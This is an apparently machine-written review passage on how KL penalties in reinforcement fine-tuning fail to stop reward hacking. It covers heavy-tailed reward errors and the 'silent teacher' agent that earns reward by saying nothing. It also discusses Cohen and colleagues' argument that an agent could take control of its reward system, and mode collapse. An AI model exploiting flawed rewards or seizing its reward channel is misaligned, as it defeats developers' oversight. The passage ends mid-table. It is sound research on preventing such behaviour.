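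To raise the average proxy reward by at least 10, a policy could produce errors above 100 in a tenth of its outputs, or errors above 1,000 in a hundredth. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such errors were to begin with:

| Errors above | Share of outputs needed | Cost if the tail falls as 1/x³ | Cost if the tail falls as e⁻ˣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
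| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

If the errors have a heavy tail, a maximiser can make the same gain with less divergence by aiming for rarer and larger errors, and the divergence needed approaches zero. With an exponential tail, the divergence needed never falls below a fixed amount, and with a normal distribution it rises as the errors get rarer and larger.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base model, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that limit. Such a policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time, so its average utility can stay at the base model's level while its proxy reward grows without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart because all benefit from training is lost, though the outputs need not be harmful.

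With light tails, a KL limit does cap the proxy reward. If the error is also independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true utility without limit. This is because the reward-tilted distribution weights each output by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), where U is the proxy reward, V is true utility and X is the error. Since V and X are independent, tilting by the proxy changes the distribution of utility exactly as tilting by the true reward would. If utility is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, its average rises by 1/β, so halving β doubles the gain.

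The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist within the divergence limit, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it might when developers cap the divergence. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. To gain more reward under the same cap, it makes the exploits more extreme and has to either exploit less often or give worse ordinary answers. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, giving worse ordinary answers loses less reward than exploiting less often.

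They also ran two tests with artificial heavy tails. In the first, they drew utility and error from known distributions and kept the best of up to 65,536 samples. When the error was normal, utility rose steadily with the number of samples. In most of the heavy-tailed cases, it rose at first, then began to fall after a hundred or a thousand samples.

In the second test, Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with an adjustable KL penalty. They treated a reward model's rating as the true utility and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used the word slightly too often. Later it filled its answers with "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. They note that capping the reward would have prevented this, though a cap can distort a reward meant to reflect rare large gains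 and losses, such as a trader's profit.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, using a small model with 1.4 billion parameters and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama 2 chat model. The small model's scores on random tokens were close to a normal distribution, as were Starling's scores on the Llama 2 texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama 2 texts are the more relevant test because the models people fine-tune don't write random tokens.

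Random sampling rarely produces the extreme values of a distribution, so they also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, while the Llama model's texts averaged 0.33. The Llama model would almost never write this sequence, so a policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from the model by about 13 nats and raise its average reward by about 0.02. With the same divergence, a policy could gain far more reward by writing ordinary text that scores well.

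These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is not a serious problem for reward models of this kind. They provide less evidence about rare disasters, because 16,000 texts would almost never include a one-in-a-million output and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The tests also measured the reward, not the error. A light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error, but the error and the true utility could both be extreme and cancel each other out.

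### Light-tailed errors that depend on the plan

The reassuring result for light tails also holds only if the error is independent of utility. In the running example, the reward has no tail because no score exceeds 1.5, but the score is most wrong about the plan that does the most harm. If that plan does 1,000 units of harm, the policy that maximises reward within 6 nats does about 415 units of harm per task on average.

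Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably depend on utility, and that weaker versions of the independence assumption often fail. In their counterexample, utility is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Utility and error both have light tails, and the error averages zero at every level of utility. But an extremely high proxy reward is far more likely to come from a large error than from very high utility. They calculate that average utility approaches 0 as the required reward rises. It actually approaches 1, the top of the range in which errors occur, but their point holds because utility stops growing.

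They suspect that dependence also explains OpenAI's earlier finding that true reward rises and then falls under optimisation, even though the reward models they tested had light tails. Text that earns an undeserved rating may have features that people dislike.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and finds that the strong form can occur even when the error has light tails. Checking that a reward model's scores look normally distributed therefore does not by itself rule out harm from optimising them.

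### Errors in the model of trusted people

A perfect reward would remove these problems, but with a flawed reward, a KL penalty also relies on the base model. Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell examine this reliance in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. In their scenario, developers trust certain people to avoid some bad outcome. The developers train a model to imitate those people, then limit how far the agent diverges from the model, but they want the agent to stay close to the people themselves.

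Limiting an agent's divergence from an imitator of trusted people does not limit its divergence from the people themselves. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still very good by the usual measure, since the people's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never would.

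Cohen and colleagues show that a very careful imitator makes errors of this kind in new situations, and that an agent can exploit them. They study an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what the person will do next. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler hypotheses get more weight, and the weights then change according to how well each program predicts the record. The argument has four steps:

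1. Take any program that has predicted the person well. Write a second program that gives the same predictions until some event E happens, and from then on chooses actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. If E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions. No amount of past data can favour one over the other.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so it has at least 2⁻ᐞ times the weight of the first.
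4. The same holds for every program the imitator considers. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives at least a 2⁻ᐞ share of its probability to the reward-seeking behaviour.

An agent that adopts the reward-seeking behaviour, π, when E happens then has a limited divergence from the imitator, ξ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \le \Delta \ln 2 \text{ nats}$$

This limit follows from the share in step 4. Their Theorem 1 gives a looser limit, about twice as large, because it divides Δ by ln 2 instead of multiplying by it. The extra length Δ is the sum of the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the reward function, the event, and a number that sets the target reward, plus a constant for the code that searches for good actions. If Δ is 20 bits, the divergence is at most 13.9 nats, about the same as from making a one-in-a-million plan certain. The agent incurs this divergence only once,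 however long it then seeks reward.

The agent can also save its allowance by imitating people until something new and simple to describe happens. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned with an agent that could get nearly the maximum reward only by taking control of the system that issues its rewards. A reward that adds up past signals has a very short description, so Δ could be small. The trusted people may never have done anything like taking control of that system, but the imitator still assigns it some probability in a situation it has no record of.

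This is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour and the agent is clever enough to find it. The third part of Δ (the number that sets the target) is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the probability the imitator assigned to the whole history so far. Cohen and colleagues say that simple patterns in the imitator's predictions would make this part smaller, but they don't estimate its size for a real system.

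### Why more data helps so slowly

The KL limit in the theorem does not depend directly on the amount of data, so developers can't count on loosening it as they collect more recordings of people, even though more recordings would normally make an imitator more accurate. More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred. For example, the simplest new thing to happen to a person last month is probably harder to describe than the simplest new thing in their second month of life.

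Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of progress is extremely slow. Over time, the length of the shortest description of any event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually falls below the logarithm of the logarithm of the time. This is partly because reaching a particular time step is itself an event. "Step one trillion" is a short description, and however much time has passed, some later step also has a short description.

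They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The comparison makes the conclusion more plausible, but the theorem covers any describable event, including ones that would not change any real network's predictions. For example, a language model might continue to predict ordinary behaviour at step one trillion because nothing about that number suggests otherwise.

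### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent based on the open model Mixtral 8x7B. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and the Mixtral base model wrote the student's. A separate model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The base model was also the imitator from which they measured the agent's divergence.

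They first tried the usual method of subtracting a fixed penalty for each token. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to stop this prevented the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a policy whose total divergence over an episode could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to earn much less reward.

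With an allowance of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the rating model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so the agents could collect many of these rewards in one episode. The first few empty messages used much of their allowance, but the base model then gave further silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, they could not produce silence every time, but they used nearly all of their allowance trying and had some success.

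GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and picked the better one, as well as the more complex and unpredictable one:

| Pair | Better | More complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

The agent with more room to optimise did worse in every comparison. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just apologised for being a bother. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real teachers than from the model meant to represent them.

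The researchers then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total allowance, which halved the average divergence per token. Yet silence was about as frequent as before with an allowance of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, because the agent used divergence once to start the pattern and then had longer to benefit from it. They recommend that developers track an episode's total divergence rather than the average per token.

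The failure was harmless, and Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show exactly the failure they predict. In their theory, strategies with nearly maximal reward are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment did not test this part of the theory. It did show an agent redirecting an imitator to a simple pattern that people rarely follow.

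The result may also have a more ordinary explanation. A few empty messages could start the kind of repetitive loop that Holtzman and colleagues observed, even if the model has no general tendency to reserve probability for simple behaviour in new situations. The outcome is the same for a developer who relies on a KL limit, but the remedy might differ, since better training could reduce looping.

### An imitator that asks for help

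Cohen and colleagues propose to measure divergence from the pessimistic imitator described earlier, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. The imitator ranks hypotheses by weight and counts one as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and α = 0.2, it keeps the first two hypotheses and drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1.

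If the first hypothesis gives the harmful plan a probability of zero and the second gives it one in 1,000, the pessimistic imitator gives it zero. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the hypotheses and leave the plan some probability, which an agent could increase. An agent held to any finite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator must also give the plan zero probability.

The guarantee depends on the imitator keeping the true hypothesis. The imitator keeps more hypotheses when α is smaller, and if α is small enough compared with the true hypothesis's starting weight, the imitator will, with high probability, never discard it. In that case the imitator never gives an action more probability than the real person does, so the agent diverges from the person no more than it diverges from the imitator. A limit on divergence from the imitator, which developers can measure, then also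 limits divergence from the person they trust.

In exchange, the agent sometimes has to stop and ask a person for help. Cohen and two co-authors proved earlier that the probability of asking falls towards zero over time. But nobody knows how to build a practical version of this imitator for a language model. Comparing several trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses.

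In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replied that if developers can extend a reward to new situations, they can probably also extend their idea of normal behaviour. The first reader thought rewards extend further, because people can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if they would not have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection, and expect their method to allow performance somewhat above the human level but not the best that a superhuman system could achieve.

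A commenter also compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes to a picture cause a classifier to mislabel it. Defences against these sometimes check the picture at several scales, and the commenter suggested doing the same for text by also penalising outputs whose summaries look abnormal. A summary in which the teacher ignores the student throughout might look much stranger than any single empty message. Nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

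### Penalising large ratios

Another response is to keep the ordinary base model but replace the KL divergence with a measure that reacts more strongly to large ratios. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α (unrelated to the α above):

$$D_\alpha(Q \,\|\, \gamma) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_a \frac{Q(a)^\alpha}{\gamma(a)^{\alpha-1}}$$

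As the order approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As it grows, the largest ratios count for more, until the divergence equals the logarithm of the largest ratio. In the running example, a policy that maximises the score within 6 nats writes the harmful plan at these rates:

| Order of the divergence | Probability of the harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 42% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.09% |
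| No upper limit (largest ratio) | 0.04% |

Zhang and colleagues also derive the best policy for orders α above 1. It discards every output whose reward r is below a threshold t and multiplies the probability of each remaining output by a factor proportional to (r − t) to the power of 1/(α − 1). As α increases, the exponent approaches zero, so the factor approaches the same value for all remaining outputs, as in a quantilizer. The reward-tilted distribution and the quantilizer are thus the two ends of one family of policies.

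For a broad class of heavy tails that excludes power laws such as 1/x³, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence provably bounds the proxy reward. This rules out the unlimited growth that Kwa and colleagues found under KL, but it does not guarantee that true utility improves.

To test the method, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a small reward model and measured quality with a stronger one. They raised the small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which gave the scores heavy tails without changing their order. Under the KL penalty, measured quality rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward usually kept rising. With Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10, quality usually rose and then levelled off.

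In a second experiment, a model learned to produce token sequences that exploit a reward model directly, and the heavy tails arose without any artificial transformation. The results showed the same pattern. However, Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the same coefficient gives a heavier penalty at higher orders. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stricter regularisation, which a stronger KL penalty could also have provided.

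### Correcting the reward instead

Stricter limits also restrict what a model can learn. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as a reason to seek an alternative to the KL penalty. Its method steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly, on the theory that the proxy reward is more accurate for such policies.

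*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Training with the original reward model worked much better with a KL penalty than without one, but training with the pessimistic model worked better without the penalty.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) keeps the penalty and replaces an uncertain reward r with a single cautious value:

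$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The average runs over the rewards that the developers consider possible. With a large β, the result is close to the ordinary average, and with a small β it is close to the worst case. Suppose the developers think there is a 90% chance that the harmful plan deserves 1.5 and a 10% chance that it deserves −1. Its average reward is 1.25, which is still higher than an honest plan's. At β = 0.1, however, its cautious value is −0.77, so training would favour honest plans. This protection grows as the penalty weakens, which is when it is most needed in the running example. But it works only if the developers consider it possible that the plan is bad. If every reward they consider possible gives the harmful plan 1.5, its cautious value is also 1.5.

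## What reinforcement fine-tuning has done to real models

Equally rewarded answers should keep their original proportions under the conditioning account of reinforcement fine-tuning, whereas the output should narrow to a few answers under the maximisation account. Researchers have tested these predictions on open models, mostly with mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. The models' output usually narrows after training, often by more than exact conditioning allows. But the penalised objective can itself have a narrow optimum, so a loss of variety alone does not show which account is right.

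### When the best penalised policy is itself narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the loss of variety follows from the objective that developers set, and would happen even with perfect training. They compare any two outputs, a and b, under the reward-tilted distribution:

$$\ln \frac{P_\beta(a)}{P_\beta(b)} = \ln \frac{\gamma(a)}{\gamma(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

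When β is small, a slight difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. In the running example, honest plans start out 200,000 times more probable than the harmful one, but a reward lead of only 0.012 would make the harmful plan equally probable.

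When two outputs earn the same reward, their relative probability stays the same as in the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a second cause of narrow output, because a correct answer that was rare before training stays rare compared with the common ones. The same property protects against a harmful plan that earns no more reward than harmless ones, since training doesn't make it more likely relative to them.

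*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict them. It proves that the penalised optimum gives every output a nonzero probability, provided the base model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an output with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output a random number, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one run with the standard penalty, the model ended up always giving the same answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

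The tilting formula does not fully explain this result. When rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a complete collapse is optimal only if the base model hardly ever wrote 2. A run that settled on 2 would have turned the base model's less likely answer into the more likely one, which the optimum never does. Something in the training process must also push the model towards a single answer.

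### How training favours the commoner answer

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation. It considers a policy with one adjustable logit per outcome, trained by small steps that raise the average reward. Let A be an outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. The odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

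$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, so the more common of two equally good answers grows faster. Suppose a model fails 80% of the time and has two correct answers, with probabilities of 12% and 8%, a 60:40 split. Solving the equation shows that the split reaches about 89:11 by the time the model succeeds 99% of the time, whereas exact conditioning would have left it unchanged.

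The paper calls complete collapse inevitable and says that the odds diverge exponentially. With equal rewards, the odds keep growing, but more slowly than that and at a declining rate, because the advantages of both correct answers shrink towards zero as failures disappear. The paper also says that the equation holds with a KL penalty, but a penalty adds a term that pulls the odds back.

In the paper's simplest experiment, an agent moves around a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions and collects a reward wherever it chooses to stop. The paper tests Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and FlowRL, a method meant to spread probability in proportion to reward. Both put most of their probability on one region, despite an added incentive to explore. Their distance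 from the target distribution was 0.028, against 0.003 for the paper's own method. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 good regions, the gap was much smaller, at 0.00052 against 0.00037. These distances are probably averages over the grid's cells, since a policy that put all its probability on one of four equal regions would differ from the target by at least 1.5 in total.

The probability multiplier that drives out rare good answers also holds back rare harmful ones. At the start of training in the running example, the honest plans have a probability of 0.2 and an advantage of 0.8, so their term in the equation is 0.16. The harmful plan has a larger advantage, 1.3, but its term is only 0.0000013, so it loses ground to the honest plans despite its higher score. In this simplified model, that continues until failures become even rarer than the harmful plan. Early training shifts the odds towards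 the honest plans, even though the policy that maximises the objective may always do harm. Real networks share parameters between outputs, so reinforcing one kind of plan can also make others more likely, and the protection is less reliable than the equation suggests.

### When the network cannot represent the ideal policy

Dymetman gives another reason why even a perfect optimiser can collapse. His five-output example showed that a weak penalty can favour a few valid answers over the base model's variety. This matters when a network cannot represent the base model conditioned on success, because almost any network can still learn to write the same correct answer every time.

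He demonstrates this in training with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The base model writes a valid one about 35% of the time. The policy being trained sees only the second token when it chooses the third, so it cannot check directly whether the third matches the first, but it can always succeed by repeating a single token.

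| β | Most probable sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The ideal policy would give about 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences that the trained policy abandons at β = 0.2. Other policies with the same handicap come much closer to the ideal distribution, but they produce many more invalid sequences. In one, only 39% of the sequences are valid. As β falls, the objective puts more weight on validity and less on matching the base model, so the repetitive policy scores best. When Dymetman removed the handicap, ordinary training still collapsed at small β, so the network's limits do not fully explain the collapse.

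Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the loss of variety on the direction in which developers measure the divergence. The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the new policy's outputs. When a model cannot match its target, minimising this divergence tends to pick one peak of the target and ignore the others, so training reinforces the first good solution it finds. Dymetman's example fits this description. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that the direction matters much less when a model is flexible enough to match its target. In their experiments, the forward KL divergence, which averages over the base model's outputs, also failed to preserve variety without a further correction.

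The loss of variety also depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. Variety collapsed in the task with two numbers, but there was no such collapse when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on open-ended requests, using a reward model to score the responses. The base model averaged 4.01 distinct kinds of response, and the models trained with the two standard methods averaged 3.96 and 3.88, differences well within the margin of error. Variety in word sequences rose after training, while variety in meaning fell slightly.

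### Remedies for low variety can make harmful plans common

GX-Chen and colleagues correct the reward so that every sufficiently good answer ends up equally probable. They choose a threshold for a good answer, take the good answer z that the base model finds most probable, and give every other good answer y the reward

$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\gamma(z)}{\gamma(y)}$$

Rarer good answers get larger bonuses, which exactly offset their low starting probability. With this change, many runs of the two-number task produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. In the chat experiment, the model trained this way produced up to 4.62 kinds of response and also scored better on a separate reward model.

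The correction treats everything above the threshold as good. In the running example, a threshold of 1 admits the harmful plan. If plans of the same kind count as one outcome, the corrected optimum produces the harmful plan as often as an honest one at every value of β, because the bonus cancels the effect of the harmful plan's one-in-a-million base probability.

The inverse-probability method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* has a similar effect. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which removes the multiplier and leads to a policy that chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5, that policy would write the harmful plan 60% of the time. In practice, the algorithm estimates probabilities from a small group of samples, so a plan that never appears gets no boost. But if the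 harmful plan appeared once in a group of 16, its reward would be multiplied by 16.

Changing the penalty to the forward KL divergence is riskier still when the reward is flawed. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its best policy:

$$Q(a) = \frac{\beta\,\gamma(a)}{\Lambda - r(a)}$$

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.1, this policy produces the harmful plan 91% of the time, compared with 0.07% under the usual penalty. Making the plan a thousand times rarer in the base model would hardly change the 91%. The forward divergence penalises a policy for no longer producing what the base model often produced, but a rare output that becomes common adds almost nothing to the penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* also finds that the forward version is vulnerable to excessive rewards.

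Researchers designed these remedies for tasks such as finding new drug molecules, where a bonus for rare answers makes sense because many different answers are useful and the score is fairly trustworthy. But if the main defence against harm is that the base model rarely produces harmful answers, the same bonus removes that defence.

### Recipes without a working penalty

Many published training recipes use a weak penalty or none. DAPO, described earlier, omits it, and Dymetman cites Liu and colleagues, who also argued in 2025 for dropping it.

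*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal reason to weaken the penalty. It proves that with a full KL penalty of any strength, the best policy never reaches perfect accuracy on a problem that the base model sometimes gets wrong. For a pass-or-fail reward, the tilting formula gives the size of this shortfall. At β = 0.1, the best policy solves a problem 99.98% of the time if the base model solves it 20% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if the base model solves it once in a million attempts.

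A developer who wants a model to find solutions that people almost never write therefore has good reason to lower β. But the penalty depends only on how rare an output was, so it restrains a brilliant proof and a harmful plan equally if each had a one-in-a-million chance. Lowering β to 0.05 would raise success on the hard problem from 2% to 99.8%, but it would also raise the probability of the harmful plan in the running example from 0.07% to 10%.

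The same β also has different effects on different base models. Dymetman calculates that to reach a 90% success rate, a developer would need β = 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it succeeds 50% of the time. He suggests setting a target success rate and calculating β from it, which would make the strength of training easier to interpret.

A training recipe may not apply the divergence penalty its developers intended. Computing the exact divergence requires summing over every possible text, so developers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two common estimates. K1 is the logarithm of the probability ratio for each sampled token, and K3 adds a term that makes the estimate less noisy. Both give the right divergence on average, but training uses the estimate's gradient, the direction in which to adjust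 the parameters, and that may still be wrong.

Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss that the algorithm minimises directly. The choice matters a great deal when the model trains on its own fresh samples:

| Estimate and where it enters | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
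| K3 in the reward | Wrong on average | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Wrong on average | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise, so a developer could set a large β and still have almost no restraint. Putting K1 in the reward, which is the correct version, also produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

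GRPO usually uses the option in the last row. When a choice is made in a single token, its gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, which protects poorly against a rare output with a high score. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that GRPO's developers may have ended up with the forward divergence by accident. In longer texts, the algorithm applies this gradient token by token to whatever the new model has written, so the formula for whole outputs is only a guide. Still, earlier calculations that assume the ordinary penalty may understate the risk for models trained this way.

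### Do trained models do anything new?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on ones it can already solve. The researchers compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They drew many samples for each problem, sometimes 1,024 or more, and counted the problem as solved if any sample was correct.

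The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. The pattern also held for DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, which its developers trained without a KL penalty. Trained models in this comparison began nearly 30% ahead on a difficult competition exam, but their base models eventually overtook them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the fall in multi-attempt success as frequent.

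Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned reasonable probabilities to the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the training had introduced no fundamentally new patterns. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger one could solve problems that its base model could not.

A claim that a base model already has some behaviour needs to include how often the model produces it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that training with a KL penalty cannot produce a success that has zero probability under the base model, but softmax gives every text a nonzero probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually solve a problem given an astronomical number of attempts. Their evidence shows more than a nonzero probability, because the base models succeeded within about 1,000 attempts, which implies that the solutions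 had probabilities of very roughly one in 1,000 or more.

Reweighting can still make a great difference to safety, because raising a behaviour from one in 1,000 samples to one in two is a 500-fold increase. If Yue and colleagues are right, a tester who drew 1,000 samples per prompt from a base model would see most of the approaches that training might later make common, but would almost certainly miss a plan that appears once in a million samples.

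### Sharpening the base model without a reward

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, report that a base model can match one fine-tuned with reinforcement learning on single attempts, without further training or a reward. Their method samples from the power distribution, which is formed by raising the probability of each whole text to a power, such as 4, and rescaling the results to sum to one. This shifts probability from improbable texts to probable ones. If reinforcement learning has the same effect, it mostly makes a model more likely to write texts that already had high probability.

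A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), explains that a low temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, whereas the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete texts. Suppose a model begins with token A 60% of the time and then has ten equally likely continuations, or begins with B 40% of the time and then has only one. At a temperature of 0.25, it would begin with A about 84% of the time. Under the power distribution with a power of 4, it would begin with B 99.5% of the time, because the single text that starts with B has a probability of 40%, while each text that starts with A has a probability of only 6%.

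Exact sampling from the power distribution is impractical, so Karan and Du repeatedly rewrite parts of a text and accept or reject each change according to the model's probabilities. The method in *Power-SMC* (2026) is 7 to 40 times faster and matched or beat theirs in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

Whether fine-tuning works like this affects how likely harmful plans become. In the running example, with plans of the same kind counted as one outcome, sharpening with a power of 4 would reduce the harmful plan's probability to about two in 10²⁴. It would also make the model fail 99.6% of the time, because failing is what the base model does most. Researchers often use "reweighting" for both sharpening by the model's own probability and tilting by reward, but only sharpening would protect against harm. Sharpening suppresses anything rare, good or bad, while tilting raises the probability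 of whatever scores well and can make a rare harmful plan nearly certain.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement fine-tuning with power sampling in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model directly with GRPO and tested it on 120 problems from four years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the problems from two of those years, power sampling did no better overall than always choosing the most probable token. On an easier set of problems, it recovered only 18% of the gain from training, and between 19% and 27% for two other models.

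It also raised the share of competition answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. This repetition resembles the loops that Holtzman and colleagues found when they searched for highly probable text. Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens. Under their settings, the reward gave the model something that its own confidence did not, but a different limit or setting might suit the method better.

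### A few decisions borrowed from the trained model

To find out what training on the reward had added, Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid of the base model and the trained model. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models differed in their most probable next token, the hybrid took its token from the trained model. It did this at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

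The most visible change was that the trained model almost always started with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing the base model to write "Wait", another word the trained model often used, cut its success rate by more than half. The trained model had learned when to pause and check its work, which a fixed rule could not reproduce.

The 4% figure understates the change. A hybrid answer averaged about 6,200 tokens, so it contained roughly 250 replacements. At each one, the base model would have picked the trained model's token at most half the time. Together, the replacements therefore make a particular answer at least 2²⁵⁰ times more probable. Most of them only changed the wording, so the probabilities of whole kinds of answer moved far less. But small choices over a long text can add up to more selection than best-of-n could apply,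 as the earlier example of a 20-step plan showed.

A larger run measured how many problems each model could solve with up to 256 attempts:

| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 61.6% |
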